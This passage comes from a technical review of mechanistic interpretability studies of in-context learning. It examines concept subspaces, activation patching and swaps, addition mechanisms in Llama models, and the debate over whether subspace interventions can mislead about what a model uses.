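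The weight of 0.24 on the second coordinate is leakage. That coordinate does not affect the label, but it is 1 in one of the demonstrations, so giving it a positive weight partly offsets the penalty's shrinkage of the first weight. For the query $(1, -1)$, whose correct label is 2, regression on the concept coordinate alone predicts 1.82, while the full regression predicts 1.46.

Without the penalty, these two demonstrations would give exactly 2 and 0. Leakage is harder to avoid when the inputs have more dimensions than there are demonstrations. Given only $(1, 1)$ with label 2, even a tiny penalty splits the weight evenly between the two coordinates.

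The general result assumes that the penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ and that there are enough demonstrations for the size of $r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the concept estimate then satisfies

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\| \le K\,\frac{\sqrt{r + \log(a/\delta)}}{M}$$

where $K$ and $a$ don't depend on the total number of dimensions, $d$. Estimating the concept is therefore harder when $r$ is larger, but not when the input has more irrelevant coordinates. The bound on leakage is less favourable, because it also grows with the total variance of those coordinates. If they are correlated with the relevant ones, part of that bound remains however many demonstrations there are.

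None of this shows that a transformer performs ridge regression. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, come closer by analysing a single layer of simplified attention. They treat a change in the kind of task as an angle between subspaces and derive conditions under which the layer generalises across all angles. Tang and colleagues use their own theory only to motivate the prediction that, in real models, a small subspace should restore the task and the remaining directions should not.

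### Restoring and swapping relations

To test the prediction, Tang and colleagues took 34 relations, such as country to capital, from CounterFact, a data set of factual statements. Each prompt had 12 demonstrations of one relation, followed by a query. They recorded the hidden state at the last token in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and looked for directions along which this state varied with the correct answer.

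They represented each answer by the unembedding vector of its first token, which is the list of numbers the model multiplies with the final hidden state to score that token. If the rows of $H$ are the hidden states and the rows of $Y$ are the matching unembedding vectors, the cross-covariance is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}H^\top Y$$

SVD then ranks the directions in the hidden state by how strongly they covary with the answers. Tang and colleagues kept the top 68 to 73 directions, the fewest needed to account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values.

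They patched this subspace from a clean run into a baseline run with the same query, using the same formula as Xu and colleagues.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.0% | 0% |
| Clean demonstrations | 66.0% | 100% |
| Patch all 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Patch the 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Patch the other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

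The paper describes the baseline in one place as prompts with shuffled labels and in another as prompts with no demonstrations. Either way, the model answers 40% of the queries correctly when the prompt gives it no consistent relation to follow, so the demonstrations raise accuracy by 26 points.

Patching the other 4,023 dimensions is a much stricter control than patching a random 73-dimensional subspace, because it copies more than 98% of the dimensions. It still has no effect, so the size of the edit can't explain the recovery.

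The remaining dimensions can also help, however. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how demonstrations changed the hidden state, then added parts of that change to a run without demonstrations. When the change came from 12 demonstrations, adding the part outside the subspace brought accuracy to 58%, compared with about 66% for the part inside and 75% for the full model.

To test whether the subspace can redirect the model, Tang and colleagues took an entity that takes part in two relations and replaced its state under one relation with its state under the other. Swapping the whole state made the model follow the injected relation 76.0% of the time in one direction and 64.0% in the other, about as often as it answers correctly when given demonstrations of those relations. Among subspaces of equal size, the learned one succeeded in 58.8% of cases, a random one in 2.3%, and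 one estimated from unrelated relations in 3.3%. With no intervention, the rate was 2.5%.

Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results with 45 of its 3,584 dimensions. Patching them recovered 83.7% of the gap. Swapping them succeeded in 59.0% and 56.0% of cases in the two directions, not far below the 69.0% and 61.0% from swapping the whole state.

### The relation or the answer?

Patching at layer 30 makes the result harder to interpret, because Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and at most two remain to run. The state almost determines the next word by then, which is why patching all of it recovers nearly the entire gap. The method also selects directions by their covariance with the answers' unembedding vectors, so these are likely the directions through which the state most directly raises the right word's score.

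A subspace found this way could restore "Paris" even if it encoded only the word itself and nothing about capitals. That would also explain why the remaining dimensions fail to restore it.

The subspace's size suggests that it holds more than the relation. If the model represented each relation with one vector, regardless of the query, 34 relations would span at most 34 dimensions. A second task gives stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B translate English words into French or Spanish, with only the demonstrations to indicate which. One vector per language would span at most two dimensions, but the same 98% criterion selected 92. Most of these presumably distinguish one word from another.

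The patches and swaps can't show whether the injected state supplies the relation or the answer, because both runs always concern the same item. Suppose the demonstrations ask for a country's language, the query is "France", and the injected state comes from a prompt asking for the capital of France. The model will answer "Paris" in either case. If the state came from a prompt asking for the capital of Germany instead, the relation should still produce "Paris", while the answer would produce "Berlin".

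Tang and colleagues have evidence that the subspace does not reflect superficial features of the prompt. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats (symbols, questions and ordinary sentences) and measured how the demonstrations changed the hidden state in each. They compared these changes using silhouette scores, which are near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the changes by relation gave a score of 0.411 in the subspace and 0.112 in the full state, while grouping them by format gave −0.007 and 0.129. The subspace therefore separates relations far more clearly than the full state does, and hardly separates formats at all. However, information about the answers could produce much the same groups, because the answers to one relation resemble each other (capitals are all cities, for example) and the same pairs of items appeared in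 every format.

Noise about twice the size of the hidden state reduced accuracy to just over 20% when confined to the subspace, but left it at about two-thirds when spread over all dimensions or over the remaining ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise of a given total size is about 7.5 times stronger in each direction when confined to 73 dimensions instead of 4,096. The test needed a control with noise confined to another 73 dimensions.

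We would most want to find a subspace for the relation in the earlier layers, before the model has settled on a word. Patching the whole state begins to work at around layers 15 to 20. In the middle layers, however, patching the small subspaces that Tang and colleagues estimated separately for each layer swapped relations less effectively than patching the whole state. They infer that the model compresses the task into a few directions in later layers. The method itself could also produce this pattern, because it searches for directions related to output words, and the model may not use those directions much until the late layers.

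### Inferring a number to add

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five demonstrations such as "5 → 9" and "3 → 7", in which the second number is always the first plus a hidden constant $k$. The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. Addition is a cleaner test than naming capitals because a query such as "2 →" gives no hint of $k$, whereas a country's name may suggest its capital even without demonstrations.

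For each $k$, the researchers averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 prompts, one for each possible query. They added a weighted sum of these averages, a kind of function vector, to the hidden state of a prompt with no demonstrations. An average over all the queries can't contain the answer to a particular query, so if the model adds $k$ to the query, $k$ must have come from the vector.

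A search for the fewest useful heads reduced the model's 1,024 to 33, whose summed outputs gave 85% accuracy, close to the 87% the model achieved with real demonstrations. Most of the 33 seemed to provide only general information, such as that the output should be a number. Replacing the outputs of 30 of them with averages over all values of $k$ still left accuracy at 79%. The other three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, supplied everything specific to $k$. Six directions per head captured 97% of the variation between the 30 tasks, and keeping only those directions gave 76% accuracy. So at most 18 directions carry enough information to identify which of 30 numbers to add.

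Hu, Yin and colleagues also intervened on ordinary prompts with five demonstrations. Replacing the three heads' outputs with their averages over all values of $k$ cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three other important heads, accuracy stayed at 86% or higher for 95% of the sets. This is better evidence of use than a successful patch, because it shows that the model relies on these heads when it works from real demonstrations. The remaining 43% accuracy suggests that the model also gets information about $k$ from other sources.

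The six directions have an interpretable structure. As $k$ increases, the heads' outputs along them rise and fall like waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. An idealised version with two of these waves shows how they could encode a number:

| $k$ | $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ | $\cos(2\pi k/50)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| 27 | −0.31 | −0.97 |

The short wave has the same value for all numbers that end in 7, while the long wave distinguishes them. In the strongest head, keeping only the four directions with short periods preserved the last digit of $k$, even when the model got the full answer wrong. Removing those four directions led to wrong last digits, which accounted for almost all of the errors. General damage to the hidden state would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

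The heads gather most of this information from the demonstrations' answers. Each demonstration contributes a signal for its own difference, $y - x$, even in prompts where the demonstrations disagree about $k$. When they agree, the errors in these signals tend to offset one another, so the model does more than average independent estimates. Hu, Yin and colleagues call this self-correction. For the strongest head, the ten pairwise correlations among the five signals add up to about −1.74. If the signals vary equally, the variance of their total is $(5 - 2 \times 1.74)/5$, or about 30%, of what it would be if they were independent.

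Not every model has such a compact mechanism. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91% of the problems with demonstrations, but its three best heads restored only 29%, and just one of them showed the periodic pattern. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while the Llama models have a token for every number in this range.

### Inferring a hidden country

Tang and colleagues did not test swaps with a different item in each run. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a close counterpart to that test. Its prompts list pairs such as "Toronto, Ottawa" and "Sydney, Canberra", then end with a city such as Shanghai. To answer "Beijing", the model could first work out the country, which the prompt never mentions.

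Hong and colleagues patched attention heads in Gemma-2-27B between prompts with different countries and different kinds of answer. For example, one prompt ends with Oshawa, a Canadian city, and the correct answer is the country's calling code, "1". Another ends with Florence, and the correct answer is the country's capital, "Rome". After a patch from the first prompt into the second, the model gave substantial probability to "Ottawa", which answers neither prompt. We would expect this if the patch supplied the country, Canada, and the second prompt still supplied the kind of answer, a capital.

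Patching just two neighbouring heads in layer 24 could change which country's capital the model gave. In one set of tests, the source prompts were about universities and calling codes, and the target prompts were about cities and capitals. After the patch, the capital of the source prompt's country was the model's first choice more than 40% of the time and in its top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. These heads evidently carry information about the country in a form that later layers can combine with different requests.

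In this experiment, the country is an item concept, and the kind of answer wanted is the task concept. A separate group of heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguishes capitals from calling codes. The model seems to keep the two kinds of concept partly apart and combine them late, so a subspace near the output could easily contain both.

With two demonstrations, the outputs of the layer-24 heads already distinguished countries to some extent, but patching those outputs had little effect. With 20, the countries were more distinct and patching worked well. So the model can represent the country before it has enough demonstrations to make much use of it.

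### Moving between tasks

Hong and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers, with one head per layer and 128-dimensional hidden states, on the addition problem alone. They averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 sequences for each value of $k$. The resulting vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of $k$, and this direction explained more than 99.9% of their variance.

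They then tested whether positions between two known tasks also had meaning. With $t_1$ and $t_K$ as the vectors for the smallest and largest constants, they steered the model with the mixture

$$(1-b)\,t_1 + b\,t_K, \qquad 0 \le b \le 1$$

If the two constants are 1 and 10, the point a third of the way along the line should make the model add 4. In these tests, the intended answer was almost always among the model's top three choices and usually came first.

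A similar model learned to continue a path around a circle of unknown radius. Two directions explained 94% to 97% of the variance between its task vectors. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest radii made the model produce points at roughly the intended intermediate radius.

Xu and colleagues' transfer experiment did not include this kind of test. In the small transformers, a position between two tasks produces the task in between, so the rest of the network uses how the tasks are arranged rather than just looking up a code for each one. This result may not extend to large language models, because the small transformers had to infer little more than a single number.

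### Why 70 dimensions and 1,200 need not conflict

The studies report very different numbers of dimensions, even for the same model.

| What varies | Model | Dimensions found | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects (Xu and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B | 1,245 | 4,096 |
| 34 relations (Tang and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B | 68–73 | 4,096 |
| 2 output languages (Tang and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B | 92 | 4,096 |
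| 30 constants to add (Hu, Yin and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B, instruct version | 6 in each of 3 heads | 128 per head |
| 4 to 16 constants to add (Hong and colleagues) | Two-layer transformer | 1 | 128 |

The difference comes partly from what the researchers varied. Giving 1,854 objects distinct positions takes far more directions than doing so for 34 relations. Xu and colleagues' method also leaves out most of what the model infers about the task, which is what Tang and colleagues looked for.

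The criteria for counting dimensions also differ. Xu and colleagues count every pattern that the layers share more strongly than shuffled data would, including weak ones. Tang and colleagues count only enough directions to cover 98% of the sum of squared singular values, which can exclude many weak directions. Suppose 50 directions have a singular value of 10 and another 1,000 have a value of 0.3. The first 50 contribute 5,000 to the sum and the rest only 90, so the 98% rule would give 50 dimensions out of 1,050. The figure of about 70 is stable under this rule, ranging from 61 to 74 as Tang and colleagues changed the amount of data and the number of demonstrations, but a different rule could give a very different figure.

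The number of dimensions also depends on how a model encodes a quantity, so it is a poor guide to how many things the model has inferred. In both addition studies, the constant $k$ is a single number. The small transformer encodes it along a line, which takes one dimension, while Llama-3 8B encodes it with several waves, so its vectors trace a curve through six dimensions in each head.

Nobody has measured how much the relation subspace and the object subspace overlap at layer 30 of Llama-3 8B, where both exist. Chance would give an overlap of about 30%. An overlap well above 30% would suggest that much of what Tang and colleagues patched was information about the item or its answer. An overlap close to 30% would support their view that the relation subspace mainly carries the relation.

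## What an intervention on a subspace can prove

Xu et al. and Tang et al. both change the part of a hidden state that lies inside a subspace, see the model's answer change accordingly, and conclude that the model relies on that subspace. This conclusion can be wrong even when the new answer is the one they intended.

### A direction that matters only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One of its components has two units, $a$ and $b$, with values $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(-1, 0)$ for the Colosseum. Later layers ignore $a$. They would respond to $b$, but $b$ is 0 for both prompts. The information that decides the answer bypasses this component along another route, $c$, which is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and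 −1 for the Colosseum. The model computes

$$y = 2b + c$$

and answers "Paris" if $y$ is positive and "Rome" if it is negative.

Now we patch the component from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt only along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states have coordinates $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$, which gives $(0, 1)$. The output becomes $2 - 1 = 1$, and the model answers "Paris".

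| Part of the component patched | $(a, b)$ afterwards | $c$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(-1, 0)$ | −1 | −1 | Rome |
| $a$ only | $(1, 0)$ | −1 | −1 | Rome |
| $b$ only | $(-1, 0)$ | −1 | −1 | Rome |
| Both units | $(1, 0)$ | −1 | −1 | Rome |
| The diagonal | $(0, 1)$ | −1 | 1 | Paris |

Makelov and colleagues call $a$ causally disconnected and $b$ dormant. The prompts differ along $a$, and patching the diagonal changes $b$ by half that difference, though $b$ never changes in normal operation. A researcher who patched only the diagonal would think that the component determines which city the model names, even though patching the whole component has no effect.

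They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The prompt mentions Mary and John going to a store and breaks off as John is giving someone a bottle of milk, so the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to find a single direction that would make the model answer "John" when patched from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. They ran the search in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream. The table gives the average reduction in Mary's lead over John, where a value above 100% means that John is ahead on average.

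| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its causally connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "causally connected" means readable by the three attention heads that do most of the copying of the name. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect when the part those heads can't read is removed, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect when its causally disconnected part is removed. The search found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

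### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, do not dispute these measurements. In their own search, the best direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer 70% of the time, and the best direction in the MLP did so 4% of the time. They object to calling the MLP result an illusion and to the test that removes the disconnected part.

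Their counterexample treats $a$, $b$ and $c$ as three units of one layer. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which is $c$ alone, is clearly genuine. But the output depends only on the state's component along $(0, 2, 1)$, so most of $c$'s direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a patch with this shortened vector has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would wrongly reject $c$'s direction.

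This result depends on leaving the vector short. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling restores the full effect. The diagonal then passes the test too, because its connected part points the same way. The test works when $a$ and $b$ form their own component, because only $b$ remains of the diagonal and patching $b$ does nothing. So the result depends on where we draw the boundary between components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three units would make the diagonal look genuine. They defend the usual boundaries by arguing that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs in real models.

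The two groups also interpret the 46.7% shift differently. The patch that produced it changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a consistent shift of this size matters because three such components together could change the answer.

Researchers still dispute how often this happens in practice and whether such a direction is part of the model's mechanism. On one interpretation, the MLP contains two real signals, along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Whether the direction counts as part of the mechanism matters less than it seems for the question of use, because signals that cancel contribute nothing to the unpatched answer. Either way, patching makes the component's normal contribution look larger than it is.

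*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to evaluate tests for this problem. It gives a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because researchers know which patches work through these added pathways, they can score methods for detecting such patches.

### Why the concept subspaces are less exposed

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because every update to a position passes through it. Both concept-subspace studies did this, and both built their subspaces from directions along which real hidden states vary, rather than searching for the directions with the largest effect on the answer. Neither subspace could therefore include a perfectly dormant direction.

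The subspace of Xu and colleagues could still include a nearly dormant direction. If a weak direction helps to reproduce a pattern shared across layers, GCCA gives it a large weight to make up for its small variation. The covariance method of Tang and colleagues favours strong directions, so it is less likely to include a dormant one.

However, their controls do not rule out the problem. In the toy network, patching the whole state ($a$, $b$ and $c$) gives "Paris" because the patch includes the genuine route, so its success is not evidence about the diagonal. Patching everything except the diagonal is no better as a control, because it gives $(0, -1, 1)$, so $y = -1$ and the answer is still "Rome", even though $c$ now favours "Paris".

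This follows from simple arithmetic. If the output is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the hidden state, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states, then

$$w \cdot P\Delta + w \cdot (I - P)\Delta = w \cdot \Delta$$

In a linear model, the effects of patching the subspace and patching the remaining dimensions add up to the effect of patching everything. So if the subspace produces the whole effect, the remaining dimensions produce none, whether or not the subspace is genuine. A real model isn't linear, but we should expect something similar close to the output, where Tang and colleagues found that the other 4,023 dimensions restored nothing. The researchers could test for dormant directions by removing from the subspace any direction along which ordinary states barely vary, then repeating the patch.

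### Maps that do the work themselves

Some features may not lie along straight directions, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why looking for them with more flexible methods is risky.

To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers can fit an alignment map, an invertible function that converts hidden states into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, copy their values from one input's run into another's, and convert the result back into a hidden state. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would return after the same change to that variable.

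Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with a perfect score exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer;
- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
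- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because each hidden state corresponds to only one input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute any variable of any algorithm from that state. After a swap, the map can produce a hidden state that leads to the required output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, and the network could be computing its answers in an entirely different way.

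The proof guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues did learn some. They used the task with Mary and John and tested smaller Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

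A rotation is much less able to compute the variable itself, because it only changes the axes used to describe a state. In the earlier example, two numbers have the same sign when two features match. A non-linear map can multiply these numbers and output the product as a "match" variable even if the network never computes one, but a rotation cannot produce that product. If swapping a linear subspace has the intended effect, the state already encoded the relevant distinction along linear directions.

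Both concept-subspace studies use linear projections. The matrix $Q$ from the transfer experiment has many free parameters, about 696,000, but it is orthogonal and Xu and colleagues tested it on new concepts, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt their results. Linear methods can still mislead, as they did with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, and they miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

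### The concept or the word?

Wu and colleagues criticise another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who fitted a direction to a single pair of facts so that patching it would replace one answer with the other. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only implement the rule "return the other prompt's answer". The concept-subspace studies use many examples, but their scoring has a similar weakness. They count a patch as successful if the model produces the source prompt's answer, so a subspace that held only that answer would pass.

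A subspace that encodes the string "moon" could pass all the published controls as easily as one that encodes the concept MOON. Comparisons with random subspaces show that the choice of directions matters, tests on new concepts show that the alignment isn't memorised, and changes of prompt format show that the subspace doesn't just encode layout.

A further experiment by Tang and colleagues illustrates how hard the two are to separate. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with ten demonstrations and replaced more and more of these with irrelevant examples. As accuracy fell, the direction that the prompt induced in the subspace turned away from a reference direction, with a correlation of 0.787 between accuracy and alignment. They interpret this as the model losing track of the task. But the reference was the unembedding vector of the correct answer, projected into the subspace. A state that points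 away from the correct answer's vector will tend to give that answer a lower score, whatever has happened to the model's representation of the task.

The objection is more serious for their study, which patches layer 30 of 32, than for that of Xu and colleagues, whose largest effects occur around layers 40 to 44 of 80. Nearly half the layers come after those, so the model may not yet have selected an output word at that point. But it may have, and GCCA would favour an early code for the word if that code persisted through the later layers.

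The best way to tell whether the subspace carries the concept or the English word would be to test the same concept in another language. Researchers could use prompts whose demonstrations pair descriptions with English words to find the difference between MOON and KNIFE in the subspace. They could then add that difference to the state for KNIFE in a prompt whose demonstrations pair descriptions with French words. The model should answer "lune" if the subspace carries the concept and "moon" if it carries the English word. Using the difference between two items, rather than the whole state, avoids copying a general instruction to answer in English. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the model turns a concept into a word.

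Hong and colleagues' patch that made Gemma-2-27B answer "Ottawa" was a successful test of this kind, but it involved two attention heads and the concept of a country. Nobody has done the equivalent for the conceptual subspace. A simpler partial check would be to remove the unembedding vectors of "moon" and "raisin" from the difference that Xu and colleagues transfer, then measure how much of the score of 17.1 remains. A large drop would suggest that the patch pushes the output directly towards a word. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because middle layers may encode words along other directions.

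### A fairer control for variance

A random subspace holds very little of the difference between the clean and corrupted states. The random control therefore shows only that editing 1,180 dimensions is not enough by itself, and any subspace of that size might still work if it held enough of the difference.

Tang and colleagues used a somewhat better control, a subspace estimated from unrelated relations. Intervening on it rarely redirected the model, so their method does not automatically produce directions that control the answer. But a subspace fitted to other relations may contain little of the difference between the two relations being tested.

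Neither study reports a patch along the directions of greatest variance. This would have been easy for Xu and colleagues, who had already computed those directions with SVD at every layer. Both studies could also report the share of the difference that each subspace captures:

$$s = \frac{\|P\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

If the conceptual subspace captured 80% and a random subspace captured 14%, we would expect their effects to differ. A control that also captured 80% but restored much less would show that the choice of directions matters.

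Similar results for the conceptual and top-variance subspaces would show little, because the two probably overlap heavily. Comparing the parts they don't share would be more useful. With an overlap of 0.8, each subspace would have the equivalent of about 236 dimensions outside the other. Researchers could patch these two remainders separately, choosing directions so that both edits captured the same share of the difference. If the conceptual remainder restored more, that would be good evidence that persistence across layers identifies directions with a special role. If not, GCCA would just be a more complicated way to find a high-variance subspace.

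### States the model never visits

In the toy network, the patch produces the state $(0, 1)$, although $b$ is never 1 on any real prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention move hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers process the new state as they would a natural one, but misleading if the new state triggers behaviour that natural states never would.

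*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It records activations from ordinary runs, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how unusual a patched activation $h$ is with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

A step is large under this distance if the activations vary little in that direction. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ have means of 0, are uncorrelated, and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The ordinary state $(1, 0)$ then has a distance of 1 from the mean, while the patched state $(0, 1)$ has a distance of 10, even though both have a Euclidean distance of 1.

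By default, the library flags distances above 2, a threshold that is too low for a large hidden state. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 91 for Llama-3.1 70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, so nearly every ordinary state would exceed the threshold. The library also labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is large, but a patch that works through the normal mechanism can have a large effect too. It would be better to compare a patch's distance with the range of distances for ordinary states that were not used to estimate the covariance.

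For the conceptual subspace, the worry is greatest in the removal experiment. The evidence there is that zeroing the subspace harms the model's performance, but zeroing may create a state that the model never produces. Xu and colleagues' comparison with a random subspace does not settle this, because the conceptual subspace has much more activity, so zeroing it changes the model's state more.

Substituting the average component disturbs the state less but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the 1,180 directions vary independently, ordinary states lie at a distance of about 34 from their average within the subspace, and almost none lie near it. An upper limit on $D$ would not detect this, because $D$ is zero at the average.

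One could also replace MOON's component with that of a different object under the same demonstrations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes causal scrubbing, an existing method that resamples activations in this way to keep tests close to natural conditions. The new component would itself be natural, but it would conflict with the rest of the state. Models seem to handle such conflicts, since restoring MOON's component in a prompt about another object recovered 98.2% of the lost log-probability. Averaging over many replacement objects would give a better estimate of how much the model depends on the subspace. These tests would also show whether the model names the replacement object, which general damage would not cause.

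Unnatural states are less of a concern when Xu and colleagues keep only the subspace. Any damage from the edit would count against their conclusion, and performance stayed close to normal at most layers. The transfer experiment is easy to check for unnatural states because the target context has a real hidden state for MOON. After the shift from RAISIN, the component inside the subspace should be closer to MOON's real component than to any other object's. It probably is, since the transferred difference worked nearly as well as one taken from the target context.

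## How attention heads build the subspace and read from it

The interventions so far edited the subspace but did not trace where its contents come from. Only attention heads can bring information from the demonstrations and the query to the last token, so Xu and colleagues looked for the heads that matter in each of their six models.

### Finding the heads

The researchers used the same three corruptions as before (of the descriptions, labels or query), but copied the clean output of only one attention head at a time into the corrupted run to measure that head's causal indirect effect.

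Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total, so some heads will seem to help by chance. Suppose a head does nothing useful, and patching it is equally likely to raise or lower the log-probability by 0.1. The probability of ten rises on ten prompts is then 1 in 1,024. Ten rises would be convincing if we had tested only one head, but among 5,120 such heads, we should expect about five to produce ten rises.

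Xu and colleagues corrected for this by randomly flipping the signs of the measured effects and recording the largest effect that any head then had. They repeated this 5,000 times and used the 95th percentile of these maxima as their threshold. If no head had a real effect, there would be about a 5% chance of any head exceeding the threshold. The test keeps only heads that raise the probability of the correct word, so it excludes heads that work against the answer, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

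### Size and alignment

Two measures relate a head to the subspace. Let $A_{\ell,k}$ hold the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$, with one row per query concept. The head's update to the subspace is $\Delta Y = A_{\ell,k}W_\ell$, and the total content of the subspace at that layer is $Y = X_\ell W_\ell$. Contribution strength compares their sizes, and alignment is the cosine similarity between them:

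$$\alpha = \frac{\|\Delta Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}, \qquad \text{align} = \frac{\langle \Delta Y, Y\rangle}{\|\Delta Y\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

Suppose $Y$ is $(3, 4)$ for a single concept in a two-dimensional subspace. A head that adds $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a strength of $1/25 = 0.04$ and an alignment of 1, because the vector it adds points in the same direction as $Y$. A head that adds $(0.8, -0.6)$ has the same strength but an alignment of 0.

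The subspace exists only from layer 38 onward in Llama-3.1 70B. For heads in earlier layers, Xu and colleagues used the layer-38 subspace, reasoning that whatever a head adds to the residual stream can stay there until later layers read it.

The right baseline for alignment is $\sqrt{\alpha}$, not zero, because $Y$ already includes the head's own contribution. If $\Delta Y$ is perpendicular to everything else in $Y$, then $\langle \Delta Y, Y\rangle = \|\Delta Y\|_F^2$, and the alignment equals $\sqrt{\alpha}$. A head with a strength of 0.04 would therefore have an alignment of 0.2 even if its output were unrelated to the other components' outputs.

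### From the demonstrations to the query to the word

In Llama-3.1 70B, the heads that matter depend on which part of the prompt is corrupted.

| Corrupted part | Where the significant heads lie | What they mostly attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions or labels | Mainly layers 17–40 | Demonstrations before layer 38, then the query and final arrow after about layer 40 |
| Query | Around layers 33–42 | The query |
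| Query | Layers 79–80 | The final arrow |

Many of the same heads matter for both descriptions and labels, which suggests that they combine the two. Corrupting the descriptions had larger effects than corrupting the labels. In the early and middle layers, the significant heads wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads did, and their output was more closely aligned with its contents. In later layers, they wrote less strongly, but their alignment stayed high.

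From this, Xu and colleagues infer that heads up to about layer 40 use the demonstrations to build the subspace, and that later layers work within it to answer the query. They suggest that heads in the last two layers then turn the result into a word. This is a reasonable guess, because a head that attends only to the final arrow can only transform information already at that position.

The other models show a similar order at different depths. The demonstration heads lie in the early-to-middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and in the middle-to-late layers of the Qwen2.5 models, where the subspace also lies. In Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, some heads matter under several corruptions and have both high strength and high alignment. The smaller models have no such clear group. Their important heads are more scattered, and some write less strongly or less coherently into the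 subspace than heads with no significant effect. Individual heads also contribute a smaller share in the larger models, which have more heads.

### Which links are causal

Patching shows that the significant heads can help restore the right answer, and the earlier interventions show that changing the subspace changes the answer. The evidence that these heads affect the answer *through* the subspace is correlational. Each head also writes outside the subspace, and its effect could come from that part. Xu and colleagues could check this by separately patching the parts of a head's output inside and outside the subspace, $P_\ell a$ and $(I - P_\ell)a$. They could also test whether the demonstration heads construct the subspace by disabling those heads in layers 17 to 40 and measuring whether the usual arrangement of concepts still forms.

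The attention patterns are correlational evidence too, since a head can attend to a token without copying anything that later layers need. The results on the two measures also have more mundane explanations. Patching a head with a large output changes the hidden state more, so heads with large effects tend to have high strength. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a head's strength falls as other components add to the total. If the contents of the subspace double in length, the strength of a head with an unchanged output falls by three-quarters.

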